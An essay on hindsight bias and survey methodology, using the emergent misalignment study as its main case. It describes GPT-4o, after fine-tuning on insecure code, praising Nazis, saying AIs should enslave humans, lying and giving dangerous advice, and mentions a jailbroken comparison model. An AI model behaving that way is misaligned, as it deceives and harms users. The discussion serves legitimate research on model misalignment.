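# Bias in surveys that ask AI researchers to predict experiment results

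## Why researchers are asked to predict results before publication

In an advance survey, a research team asks people to predict or rate an experiment's result before they see it. Economists and psychologists use such surveys, and some AI safety teams now use them for experiments on language models. Typically, the team already has a striking result. Before publishing, it describes the experiment to other researchers and asks what they would have expected. If their predictions are wrong, the paper can include reported surprise, a published statement that researchers did not expect the result.

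Fine-tuning means training a language model on a smaller set of examples after its main training, to change how it behaves. Misalignment is behaviour, or a tendency towards behaviour, that goes against what a model's developers and users intend, such as deceiving the user or offering harmful advice. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. A team reported it in 2025, along with a survey of other researchers conducted beforehand.

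Researchers are asked to predict results before publication because, once they know a result, neither they nor anyone else can reliably say whether they would have expected it.

### Hindsight bias

Research findings can seem obvious once people have read them. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes how the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld illustrated this in 1949, when he reviewed a large study of American soldiers in the Second World War. He began with a list of false findings, each with a ready explanation. One was that men from the countryside had been in better spirits than men from the cities because they were used to hardship. Another was that southerners had stood the heat of the South Sea islands better than northerners because they were used to hot weather. He then told readers that the city men had actually been in better spirits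 and the southerners had coped no better with the heat. He added that readers would have found the real findings obvious too if he had given those first.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a result more predictable once one knows it. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, measured it in three experiments. In the first, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with an added final sentence that presented one of the four outcomes as what had really happened, which was false for three of those groups.

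In Fischhoff's study, students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%. Students who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%, even though they were asked how probable it had been in light of the passage. This was the widest gap among 24 such comparisons. In all 24, people who believed the reported outcome had happened rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Being told that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. The increase in odds was proportionally larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand, so hindsight distorts the odds most when people judge striking results.

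The students' reasons changed along with their estimates. Fischhoff also had them rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each fact in the passage was. Students who thought the British had won rated the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78, compared with 4.11 among students who thought the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who didn't know the outcome. Readers of a finished AI paper are in the same position. They notice the details of the training data that point towards the result, and can easily believe they would have noticed them beforehand.

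People largely failed to correct for this when they tried. In the second experiment, 80 students who had each read an outcome tried to answer as they would have without knowing it. The average gap shrank only from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered, and a gap of 8.7 points remained between those who knew an outcome and those who did not. Fischhoff also describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, then tried to recall their estimates between two weeks and six months after the trips. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had occurred.

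These studies concerned a war, a riot, two people in therapy and a president's diplomacy. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, turned to scientific experiments and to observers who call a study unnecessary because its results were predictable. According to the summary in Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, all participants read how certain experiments worked. One group then learned the results, while the other considered the same results as hypothetical. Those who knew the results found them less surprising and thought them more likely to replicate. Asking people to explain how the opposite result could have occurred weakened the effect but did not remove it. Chen and colleagues repeated one of Slovic and Fischhoff's experiments in 2021 with 608 participants. FORRT's atlas of replications, in its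 entry *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, lists that attempt as successful, with an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

The evidence for hindsight bias is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to replicate the 1975 paper. Chen and colleagues succeeded, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60, but the other two attempts, from 2024 and 2025, failed. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations. Munnich and colleagues found little hindsight bias in two experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 students. But all participants had to explain an alternative outcome just before giving their ratings, which the researchers suspect undid the bias. The groups were also small, with about 37 or 55 people in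 each, so a comparison between two groups would miss an effect of 0.40 roughly half the time.

Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a more recent challenge, a 2026 study in which Blank and colleagues asked 351 people presenting posters at scientific conferences how expected their own results had been. Some had preregistered, recording their hypotheses and analysis plans before seeing the data, which should protect against hindsight bias. Preregistration made no difference to their answers (a correlation of −0.01). Blank and colleagues conclude that psychologists have overestimated how general the bias is. However, their study had no group that rated the results without knowing them, so it cannot show how large the bias was among the presenters. It also did not test how outsiders judge someone else's surprising result.

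The studies suggest that hindsight bias is modest on average and varies a good deal with the task. Even a modest bias makes retrospective testimony unreliable, because there is no way to tell how far a given person's memory has shifted. If a colleague reads a paper on misalignment and says everyone already knew the result, that is weak evidence that anyone did. The authors' own memory of being astonished is not much better, since they have an interest in the result seeming surprising. Settling whether a result was expected requires predictions recorded before people knew it.

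### The case for collecting forecasts

In *Predict science to improve science*, the economists DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) proposed routinely collecting predictions of a study's results before the study begins. They observed that researchers judge a new result partly by how surprising it is, but have no systematic way to record what the field believed beforehand. Without that record, nobody can measure how far a result should shift opinion, or how far it did.

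DellaVigna and colleagues also argue that predictions help show when a null result, in which an experiment finds no effect, is worth publishing. Journals rarely publish null results because they seem uninteresting, but that is true only if people expected no effect. The researchers suggest comparing a result with the average expert prediction rather than with the hypothesis of no effect. If experts expected a job-training scheme to raise employment by five percentage points and it had no effect, the result contradicts what the field believed and deserves attention. The same reasoning applies to AI safety. A fine-tuning experiment that leaves a model's general behaviour unchanged seems unremarkable unless an advance survey shows that most researchers expected a change.

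Forecasts can also help researchers choose what to test. DellaVigna and colleagues imagine a research team helping a city recruit a more diverse police force. The team has a dozen ideas for reaching minority applicants but only enough participants to test three. If it has recorded its members' forecasts for several years and knows whose were accurate, it can combine their forecasts for the new ideas, giving more weight to the better forecasters. It can then drop the ideas that seem unlikely to work and test those whose results are most uncertain.

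An AI team that surveys colleagues about a finished experiment with a striking result gets only the first of these benefits, a record of what colleagues expected before seeing the result. The team has already chosen its design and has no null result to justify publishing. The survey's value therefore depends entirely on how accurately it records those expectations.

Economists set up the Social Science Prediction Platform with the Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences to collect forecasts systematically. A research team posts a survey of 5 to 15 minutes, and forecasters, mostly academics, answer it without seeing one another's predictions. Vivalt's *Forecasting Research Results* explains that the platform keeps a time-stamped, third-party record of when the team obtained the forecasts. The team can look at them early to improve its design, or wait so that it can show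 they did not influence its analysis. Vivalt's early call for projects ruled out any that already had results. Forecasters mainly estimate the size of an effect, ideally with their uncertainty around it, which gives more information than a yes or no. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) reports 100 projects and 53,298 forecasts between 2020 and 2024, and finds that the average forecast was informative but too high.

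A survey that the team itself runs after the experiment lacks most of these safeguards, but the timing alone need not be a problem. Fischhoff notes that in five other experiments, people's probabilities did not depend on whether the event was in the past or the future, as long as they did not know the outcome. An advance survey can therefore be sound even when the surveyor already has the result, provided that nothing about the result leaks into the survey.

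### Three sources of error

Asking researchers for predictions before results are published keeps hindsight from biasing their answers. But there are three ways the answers can still misrepresent what the field believed.

Whether a report can truthfully say that "experts were surprised" by a result can depend on which experts the surveyor asked. In work with Aidan Coville of the World Bank, Vivalt found that policymakers had systematically higher expectations of social programmes than researchers did. A programme with no effect would therefore have surprised the policymakers but confirmed what many researchers thought.

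The way a surveyor describes an experiment or words a question can also change respondents' answers, which is called a framing effect. Suppose a team has fine-tuned a model on insecure code. It could accurately tell respondents either that it then tested the model's behaviour or that it then asked the model how humans and AI systems should live together. The second description draws attention to a kind of answer that respondents might never have considered, and may lead them to think a disturbing one more likely.

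The remaining source of error is the demand effect, a change in answers caused by what respondents believe the surveyor wants or has found. Someone surveyed by a team known for alarming findings may assume that the team wouldn't run a survey about a dull result, and so rate the alarming outcome as likely without thinking about the experiment. That would make the result seem less surprising. A friend of the team might instead guess that it hopes to report a surprise and, to help, rate the alarming outcome as unlikely, which would make the result seem more surprising.

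### Low probability, surprise and absence of prediction

"Experts did not expect this" can stand for any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

A low probability for a result means little without the probabilities that experts gave the alternatives, because the figure depends on how finely the surveyor divides the possibilities. Fischhoff's students, given four possible outcomes of the Gurkha war, put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%. They thought a British victory improbable, but it was still their best guess of the four, and the British did win. With ten outcomes on the list, even the most likely one may get only 20%.

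A surprise rating is a judgement of how unexpected an outcome would be, usually on a scale of a few points, and is not equivalent to a probability estimate. Foster and Keane, in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, treat surprise as a sense of how hard an outcome is to explain. A particular hand of cards is extremely improbable but surprises nobody, because it needs no explanation. Munnich and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read about someone who overslept on an important day. Those who were given a plausible reason, a power cut that had silenced the alarm, found it less surprising than those who had to think of a reason themselves. In Munnich and colleagues' own data, people who found a result more surprising tended to think it less likely to replicate, but the correlations ranged from −0.52 to about zero across eight comparisons. Whether a result will replicate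 is a slightly different question from whether it would occur in the first place, but these correlations give reason not to read surprise ratings as probabilities.

The fact that nobody predicted a result is weak evidence that it was surprising if nobody was asked to predict it. Most specific experimental results, including unsurprising ones, have no published prediction. A survey that lists the outcome among its options can't show whether anyone would have predicted it, because the list gives respondents the idea. Respondents who would never have thought of an outcome may still give it 20% when they see it listed. To learn whether anyone would have predicted it, the surveyor has to ask an open question and let respondents name outcomes themselves.

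A group's average forecast for a result can be low even when some members confidently predicted it. If 90 of 100 researchers give a result no chance and the other ten give it a 90% chance, the average is 9%. Most of the group would presumably find the result very surprising, but it would be worth finding out what the other ten knew.

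## The emergent misalignment survey: what was asked and how it was reported

To judge a claim that experts were surprised, a reader needs to know who was surveyed, what they were shown and how they answered. Owain Evans, the emergent misalignment paper's senior author, has given short public accounts of its survey that leave out most of this. Later papers describe the survey in stronger terms than he did.

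### The experiment

Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and colleagues released the paper in February 2025. Evans runs Truthful AI, a small AI safety non-profit in Berkeley. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's stronger models at the time, on 6,000 examples in which a user who seems to be a novice asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The team then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, and some of its answers were vicious. When asked whom it would invite to a dinner party, it sometimes listed leading Nazis. When asked for its thoughts on humans and AI, it sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans. It also gave bored users dangerous advice. Evans told the podcaster Daniel Filan in June 2025 that the original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers in thousands of samples.

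Evans (2025) described three comparison models in an April talk, *Emergent Misalignment*. The first was trained on nearly identical requests but with secure code, and it showed no misalignment. The second was trained on insecure code that the user had asked for, say for a computer security class, and it mostly showed no misalignment either. The third was a jailbroken model, which the team had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It gave few misaligned answers to the neutral questions, whereas the misaligned model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests. The team concluded that it had found something other than jailbreaking.

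How often the model misbehaved depended on the questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the team highlighted, and about 6% of the time on another 48 that the team had preregistered. In the replies to *Nature*'s referees that accompany Betley's *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the team explains that it used the preregistered questions to check that the effect was not an artefact of the original eight.

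Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, and in many other models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reproduces it, but finds it highly sensitive to minor features of the training data. In those experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but the researchers then found that the correction depended largely on response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that any single rate of misalignment depends on the judge, the cut-off and the choice of questions, and that models with similar rates can misbehave in very different ways.

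In a survey, "emergent misalignment" can refer to different outcomes, so whether researchers predicted it correctly depends on which outcome they were asked about. A respondent who reads that a model sometimes praises Nazis is judging something different from one who reads that it gives misaligned answers to 6% of a fixed set of questions.

The team found the effect by accident. It had been studying whether models can describe their own behaviour, and the model trained on insecure code gave itself low scores when asked to rate its alignment from 0 to 100. Betley wondered whether the model really was misaligned, tried some open-ended questions and got the first egregious answers. Evans told Filan that no theory had led them to the effect, and that nobody had noticed the tendency before November 2024. The team presumably ran its survey after it knew the result, in the three months or so before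 the paper's release.

### What Evans has said about the survey

Evans described the survey publicly in February 2025, when the team released the paper. Researchers were given a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and rated how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the anti-human statements.

He has mentioned the survey in at least two interviews since. He told Filan that the team had surveyed "AI researchers and safety researchers" before releasing the results, and that these researchers "really did not predict this kind of thing". In mid-2026 he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the team had done "a little survey". He said the team had asked people whether they could predict the result, without telling them that it already had this surprising result, and that they had not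 expected it.

The basic design was sensible. Respondents answered before the results were public and didn't know which outcomes had occurred, so hindsight bias could not affect their ratings. The other entries on the list were presumably decoy outcomes, plausible results that did not occur, included to help hide the real ones. How well they hid the real ones depends on which decoys were chosen.

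Evans's accounts differ on what respondents had to do. In February 2025 he said that they rated outcomes on a list. In the interviews he said that they did not predict the result. Someone who rates a model praising Hitler as very surprising has judged that one outcome, but hasn't said what they expected instead, and may have had no idea. The survey could have included both tasks, but it seems more likely that Evans was speaking loosely in the interviews. His February account deserves the most weight because it is the closest in time to the survey and the only one that describes the procedure.

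None of the three accounts gives the number of respondents, though "little" suggests that there were few. Evans did not claim that they were unanimous, and even a unanimous answer from a small sample would be limited evidence of what the field thinks. If 12 researchers chosen at random had all rated the result surprising, up to 22% of the field could still have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 unanimous respondents, the limit would be 3%.

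He also did not explain how the team found the researchers it surveyed. "AI researchers and safety researchers" could mean a few acquaintances in Berkeley or a broad sample of people who publish at the main machine learning conferences.

The missing ratings are at least as serious a problem. Evans reported neither the scale nor any averages, and he named none of the other entries. Suppose respondents rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and gave the real results an average of 4.5. The real results stood out if the other entries averaged 2. But if the others averaged 4.3, nearly everything on the list surprised respondents, and we could learn little from the ratings about emergent misalignment in particular.

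His remark that Hitler and the anti-human statements stood out implies that respondents found some of the other results less surprising, but he did not say which. The paper also reported that the model lied more and repeated more misconceptions, and a researcher could easily expect those changes but be astonished by the references to Nazis. The accounts leave out how the survey described the training data and whether respondents learned that the model behaved normally most of the time.

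Evans ended his April 2025 talk by asking whether researchers could predict behaviour like emergent misalignment instead of discovering it by accident, but he did not mention his team's survey. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the *Nature* version of the paper, states that, to the best of the authors' knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour, and that machine learning researchers had generally considered the results surprising. It cites no survey for either claim.

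### How later papers described it

A second group of researchers, working on ways to reproduce emergent misalignment in smaller models, cited the survey in the abstracts of two papers. Turner, Soligo and colleagues presented *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* at a workshop in 2025. Soligo, Turner and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The table shows their descriptions of the survey next to Evans's.

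| Account | Respondents | What they did or what the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Evans, February 2025 | Researchers | Rated a long list of possible results and found the real ones highly surprising |
| Evans to Filan, June 2025 | AI researchers and safety researchers | Did not predict "this kind of thing" |
| Turner and colleagues, 2025 | Experts | The result was "highly unexpected" |
| Soligo and colleagues, 2026 | Experts | "a pre-registered survey of experts failed to predict this result" |
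| Evans to 80,000 Hours, mid-2026 | People | Did not expect the result, in "a little survey" |

Turner and colleagues stayed fairly close to what Evans had said. "Highly unexpected" is a fair summary of "highly surprising". They changed "researchers" to "experts", which implies that the respondents had relevant expertise. Evans's accounts don't give enough information to judge whether they did.

They also broadened the claim. Evans's respondents rated the particular results in his team's paper, most of which came from training on insecure code. Turner and colleagues wrote that the survey had shown that emergent misalignment was unexpected, and they defined it as broad misalignment after fine-tuning on any narrowly harmful dataset. Their own datasets were bad advice in plain English. A researcher might be very surprised that training on insecure code leads a model to praise Hitler, but much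 less surprised that a model trained to give bad medical advice also gives bad advice about money.

By 2026 the description had changed further. Soligo and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the respondents "failed to predict" the result. This sounds as though the respondents made incorrect forecasts, but in Evans's most detailed account they rated a list. Soligo and colleagues could have based their wording on Evans's June 2025 interview with Filan.

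Both papers use the survey to argue that the field understands language models poorly. Turner and colleagues wrote that it demonstrated "critical gaps in our understanding of model alignment", and Soligo and colleagues that it highlighted a poor understanding of how models generalise. A small survey about one experiment is weak evidence for this claim, though the claim may well be true. Both abstracts mention the survey near the start, where authors explain why their topic matters and have little room for caveats and good reason to put the point strongly. Someone who read only the abstracts wouldn't know that the man whose team ran the survey calls it little.

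### Was the survey preregistered?

Preregistering the survey's questions and planned analysis would mainly protect against selective reporting, which means publishing a survey when it shows surprise and leaving it out when it does not. Once a team has publicly registered a survey, it is hard for them to leave out a disappointing result. If Soligo and colleagues are right that the survey was preregistered, its results are more trustworthy.

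The term may also mislead readers into thinking that respondents made their predictions before the experiment. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the team already had its result. Any registration could therefore have covered only the survey.

Evans's three accounts don't support calling the survey "preregistered", and neither do the authors' replies to the *Nature* referees, which use the word for the 48 evaluation questions. The 2025 paper by Turner and colleagues doesn't use the word, though four of its five authors also wrote the 2026 paper.

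Most likely, someone summarising the work a year later confused the survey with the original experiment's evaluation questions, which were preregistered. Another possibility is that "prior to publication", the phrase in the 2025 abstract, became "pre-registered" when Soligo and colleagues rewrote the sentence. Both explanations are inferences, and Soligo and colleagues could know of a registration that Evans never mentioned, because the two groups know each other. The forum post that accompanied the 2025 paper, also called *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, thanks Daniel Tan, a joint first author of the original paper, for conversations and feedback. Mia Taylor, a co-author of the 2025 paper, has written other papers with Betley and Evans. A link to a dated document would settle the matter, but until someone provides one, it is safer to assume that the survey was not preregistered.

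### The referees' dispute

*Nature* published the referees' reports with the paper, and the referees disagreed about whether the result was surprising. Referee 1 called the step from insecure code to hatred of humanity "very surprising" because the two seem so different on the surface. This referee was also struck that the effect disappeared when users had asked for the insecure code, and recommended acceptance.

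Referee 2's view is less clear. In the first report, the referee described the result as novel and as an "unexpected generalisation effect", though of questionable significance. In the second report, on the revised paper, the referee argued that the result wasn't surprising. Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that language models share a "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that governs whether it refuses a request. Referee 2 reasoned that a narrow dataset could therefore naturally teach a model to stop refusing, and that the change would spread beyond the dataset's subject. The referee added that the paper's scientific value seemed to depend entirely on its being a "surprise discovery".

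This change of wording could be hindsight bias. By then, several follow-up papers had appeared, some proposing mechanisms, and the authors had summarised them in their first reply. But Referee 2 had already asked about the refusal direction in the first report, and "unexpected" there may only have meant "unintended". Readers can't tell which explanation is right, and the referee may not be able to either.

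Betley and his co-authors replied that the referee had confused refusal with emergent misalignment. They said refusal matters when a user asks for something harmful, such as instructions for a bomb, whereas emergent misalignment appears in answers to harmless questions. They noted that their jailbroken model had lost its refusals and behaved very differently from the one trained on insecure code. They added that Arditi himself had since written about emergent misalignment without mentioning the refusal direction.

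On refusals, the team has a better argument than Referee 2. Someone reasoning from the refusal research would have predicted a model that helps people make bombs. The team's model mostly still refused such requests, but it produced text about enslaving humanity in reply to an innocent question. The outcome Referee 2 called unsurprising was therefore somewhat different from the one the team found.

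The distinction is less clear than the reply suggests, however. A commenter on the *Model Organisms* forum post wrote that on the preregistered questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 5.7% of the time after training on insecure code and 5.2% of the time after jailbreaking. If those figures are right, the two models' rates of misaligned answers differed greatly on the eight highlighted questions but hardly at all on the wider set. Even with similar overall rates, the models may have misbehaved in different ways.

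Referee 2's second argument, which the authors answered less convincingly, was that the result might be goal misgeneralisation, where a model picks up an objective during training and then pursues it in situations where its developers did not intend it to. The referee suggested that the model had simply inferred a hidden objective from the insecure code and carried it over to ordinary conversation. The authors strongly disagreed, arguing that the harmful answers were too varied to reflect any objective. Yet in their supplement they say the best current explanation is that models infer the malicious intention behind the training data and generalise it to other contexts. An intention is not quite an objective, but the two explanations are close enough that the authors should have taken Referee 2's point more seriously.

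The authors did not mention the survey in this exchange. In their first reply they wrote that "experienced researchers find this result genuinely surprising", but offered no evidence. When Referee 2 then said outright that the result wasn't surprising, the authors argued about refusals. The survey's ratings, which came from researchers who hadn't seen the result, would have been the most direct answer available. The authors may have considered the survey too small or informal to mention to *Nature*'s referees, though that is a guess.

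### People who say they expected it

Other readers have said the result fitted what they already believed. One commenter on an AI safety forum wrote that they had always assumed training would generalise in all sorts of crazy ways, and that emergent misalignment was exactly the kind of thing they would have predicted five years earlier.

That may be true of the commenter, but nobody can check it, because they wrote the comment after the result was known and cited no dated prediction. The comment also describes a class of results rather than this one. The commenter's examples of what a model might turn out to care about were wireheading (manipulating its own reward signal), some weird moral principle, and predicting the next piece of text in some ideal sense. They did not mention a model that learns to write insecure code and then praises Hitler. Someone who expects strange generalisation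 of some unknown kind would have felt equally vindicated if insecure code had made the model unusually religious.

It isn't clear that the result belongs in that class. According to Filan, AI safety researchers, including the noted pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky, commonly saw it as very good news. They thought the model had learned a general direction from good to evil, and that training on a little evil had moved it along that direction. That would be a rather orderly way to generalise, and developers might use it to push models towards good. These researchers took the result as a sign that training is tidier than they had feared, while another reader took it as confirmation that training is chaotic.

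The forum comment is also compatible with the survey results, because the comment was about the general pattern and survey respondents rated particular outcomes. A person can expect fine-tuning to have strange side effects and still mark "the model praises Hitler" as very surprising when they see it in a long list.

Claims of surprise made after publication need similar care. Hindsight tends to make known results seem less surprising, so Referee 1's report of surprise deserves a little more weight. But people who found the result startling were more likely to talk about it. Evans told Filan that the result was easy to explain in a tweet and reached people who follow AI but aren't researchers. The reactions that spread this way are a poor sample of what researchers thought.

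The authors' statement that nobody had predicted such behaviour is also difficult to test. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theoretical argument for expecting it. But a related idea was in circulation, the "Waluigi effect", an informal proposal that training a model to play a good character makes the opposite character easier to bring out. Referee 1 mentioned it, and Evans said in his April talk that people had asked him about it. He doubted that it explained the result, because base models, which are not trained to act as helpful assistants, showed the same behaviour. Even so, someone who took the idea seriously in 2024 might have rated the result as less surprising than most people did.

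Later explanations make the result even harder to judge fairly, because anyone who has heard them will struggle to see the experiment as it looked in the winter of 2024. Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that general misalignment fits the training data better and is more stable. Evans's more intuitive version is that an assistant that is malicious about Python code and kind about everything else would be a very odd character, unlike anything in the text that models learn from, so a generally bad character is easier for the model to adopt.

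The commenter who compared the rates on the preregistered questions did more than claim to be unsurprised. They thought that a model generalises misalignment as it does any other concept, and that "emergent misalignment" no more deserves a special name than "emergent sportiness" would. They also predicted that the sudden shift during training that Turner and colleagues had reported would not appear in base models, and that base models would need many fewer training steps before they began to give misaligned answers. The second prediction was not entirely new, since Evans had said in April that the gap between models trained on insecure and secure code seemed to open even earlier in base models. But both are in writing, and an experiment could prove either wrong.

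## Choosing whom to ask

Most teams that run an advance survey use a convenience sample, asking people who are easy to reach, such as colleagues, instead of sampling from a defined population. Their papers then describe what "researchers" or "experts" expected. To judge that description, a reader needs to know whom the word refers to, how the team found its respondents and who replied.

### Which experts?

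When someone says that emergent misalignment surprised experts, "experts" could mean at least three groups. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and spend much of their time imagining how models could go wrong. Fine-tuning specialists know from practice what side effects extra training tends to have, but few have had reason to train a model on deliberately bad examples. Machine-learning researchers in general include people who work on weather forecasting or protein structure and may never have fine-tuned a language model.

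The significance of a surprising result depends on who is surprised. If fine-tuning specialists are surprised, the result conflicts with practical knowledge of what training does. If alignment researchers are surprised, the people whose job is to anticipate dangerous behaviour did not anticipate this example of it. Surprise among machine-learning researchers in general may show only that few of them follow the subject. The "experts" whom Turner and colleagues mention could belong to any of these three groups.

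A surveyor can avoid this ambiguity by writing down a rule for who belongs to the population before contacting anyone. The economists DellaVigna and Pope did roughly this in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2017; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018), a study of how well academics forecast experiments. They took most of their names from the programmes, participant lists and committees of particular conferences on behavioural economics and decision-making, and ended up with over 600 people. A comparable rule in AI might include everyone who has published on fine-tuning language models at one of the main machine-learning conferences in the past two years. Anyone could reconstruct that list and count the names, so the surveyor could report what share of the population had answered.

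DellaVigna and Pope then cut their list to 314 by leaving out graduate students and anyone neither of them had a connection to, because they didn't want to seem to be sending spam. Even in this unusually careful study, therefore, the forecasts come from experts who had some connection to DellaVigna or Pope.

### Colleagues, open calls, panels and authors

The table compares four ways to find respondents for a survey about an unpublished AI experiment.

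| Respondents | Cost | Secrecy before release | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | Almost nothing, with answers in days | Good, if the team trusts them | They think like the team and may know the result |
| Volunteers from an open call on a forum | Almost nothing | None | They already follow the subject closely |
| A recruited panel | High: recruitment, payment and upkeep | Fair, with a confidentiality agreement | Regular forecasters may predict better than the field does |
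| Authors of relevant papers | Moderate: compiling a list, writing to strangers, sending reminders | Poor, since some are competitors | Many won't reply, and those who do may be unusual |

An open call reaches strangers for free, but the team has to make its experiment public first. Respondents may also be able to see a result before predicting it, as in one thread on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. Woodruff's *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, posted there in 2025, reported that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time after he fine-tuned it only to express unpopular tastes in music, architecture and similar matters. A commenter doing related research invited readers to predict what would happen with profanity, African American English and possibly autistic speech. The commenter had already run the first two experiments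 and posted the profanity result, and asked readers to predict before clicking through.

Nobody in the thread seems to have offered a prediction about profanity. The write-up appears to be a post called *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, so anyone who saw the title knew the answer. The commenter also hadn't specified what readers should predict. According to the post, the fine-tuned model mostly behaved like a person who swears a lot, in largely harmless ways, and the automatic grader marked down some acceptable answers for their language. A reader who predicted misalignment and one who predicted none could therefore both have claimed to be right.

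The audience was also unusual because these readers had just learned that a dataset with nothing obviously harmful in it had caused emergent misalignment, and one had asked whether anything didn't cause it. Many of them would probably have predicted misalignment from profanity automatically. Surveying them would have made the result look less surprising than it was to researchers who hadn't been following the subject.

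A recruited panel can keep a result confidential and reach beyond the team's friends, but someone has to pay for it. The Sloan Foundation and an anonymous donor fund the Social Science Prediction Platform, according to BITSS's *Forecasting Social Science Results*. DellaVigna and Pope wrote personally to each of their 314 experts, sent an automatic reminder after two weeks, and then wrote personally again to those who hadn't finished. They also promised to pay five randomly drawn respondents up to $1,000 each, depending on their accuracy.

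Vivalt argues that a shared panel would reduce the number of requests experts receive, since hundreds of research teams may otherwise approach the same few people. Its organisers could also track who forecasts well and build a panel of strong forecasters. That would help a team choosing between experiments, but it could mislead a team that wants to know what its field believed, because the best forecasters are not typical of the field and might have expected a result that surprised most researchers.

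People who have published relevant papers best match what readers usually mean by "experts", and a team can count them. But they are also the people best placed to run the experiment themselves once they have read a description of it, which is the main reason teams with an unpublished result ask colleagues instead.

### What goes wrong with colleagues

Colleagues may have heard the result over lunch or read it in a draft, and hindsight bias makes a result they already know seem more expected than it was. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes a reply in which Evans says his respondents did not know his team's results, but a half-remembered remark that a model trained on insecure code had done something odd could still shift a rating. A surveyor can ask at the end whether respondents had heard anything about the experiment, and report the answers with and without those who had.

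Colleagues also share the team's assumptions. People who work together read the same papers and discuss the same ideas, so a result that surprises one of them is likely to surprise the rest, even if another group would have predicted it. This makes the result look more surprising than it was to the field. If the team ran the experiment because its theory predicted the result, colleagues who hold the theory would predict it too, and the result would look less surprising than it was. But a team has the most reason to run an advance survey when the result surprised its own members, so surveys of colleagues probably overstate surprise more often than they understate it.

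An AI safety team's colleagues may be unusually worried about AI or unusually well informed about it. Worried people readily believe that a model will turn malicious, and well-informed people may know of unpublished results that suggest it will. Both groups will tend to find an alarming outcome less surprising than most machine-learning researchers would. But a well-informed researcher who has spent months trying and failing to make GPT-4o misbehave might be more surprised than most people when it praises Hitler.

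Finally, the people who reply differ from those who don't, and the direction of this bias is the hardest to guess. Researchers who expect the experiment to show nothing may find the survey dull and ignore it. The replies would then come disproportionately from people who expected something to happen, which would make the result look less surprising. But the specialists most likely to predict the result may be too busy to answer, which would make it look more surprising. The first effect seems a little more likely in a survey about misalignment, because interest in the subject is a large part of why anyone would answer.

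Even with a good response rate, this error can be large. DellaVigna and Pope got completed surveys from 213 of the 314 people they approached, or 68%. Suppose an AI team did equally well and 80% of its respondents found the result surprising. Those respondents make up 54% of everyone the team approached, so the share of the whole group who would find the result surprising could be anywhere from 54%, if none of the nonrespondents would, to 86%, if all of them would.

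Leaks, worry and inside knowledge mostly make a survey less likely to find that a result was surprising. A team that still finds surprise among anxious, well-informed people who hadn't heard the result therefore has somewhat better evidence than those faults suggest. Shared assumptions and colleagues' wish to please are more serious threats to such a claim.

### How large the error can be

The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for how far the average answer in a sample lies from the average in the whole population:

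error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that answered. The standard deviation σ measures how much opinions vary across the population. If everyone held the same view, σ would be zero and a single respondent would be enough. The correlation ρ is between a person's opinion and whether that person answered, measured across the whole population. It is zero if those who answered hold the same views on average as those who didn't, and positive if people who find the result surprising were more likely to answer.

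If 30 people from a population of 500 alignment researchers answer a yes-or-no question about whether a result is surprising, f is 0.06 and √(0.94/0.06) is about 3.96. If opinion in the population is evenly divided, σ is 0.5, its maximum for a yes-or-no question. With ρ = 0.1, the error is 0.1 × 3.96 × 0.5, or about 0.20. About 70% of respondents would therefore say the result is surprising, even though only 50% of the population finds it so.

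In this example, a correlation of 0.1 means that 21 of the 250 researchers who would be surprised took part, compared with 9 of the 250 who wouldn't. Those who would be surprised were therefore a little over twice as likely to be in the sample, which could easily happen if a team approached people it knew. A correlation of 0.1 is fairly large here because the maximum for this yes-or-no question is about 0.25, which would occur if every respondent would be surprised.

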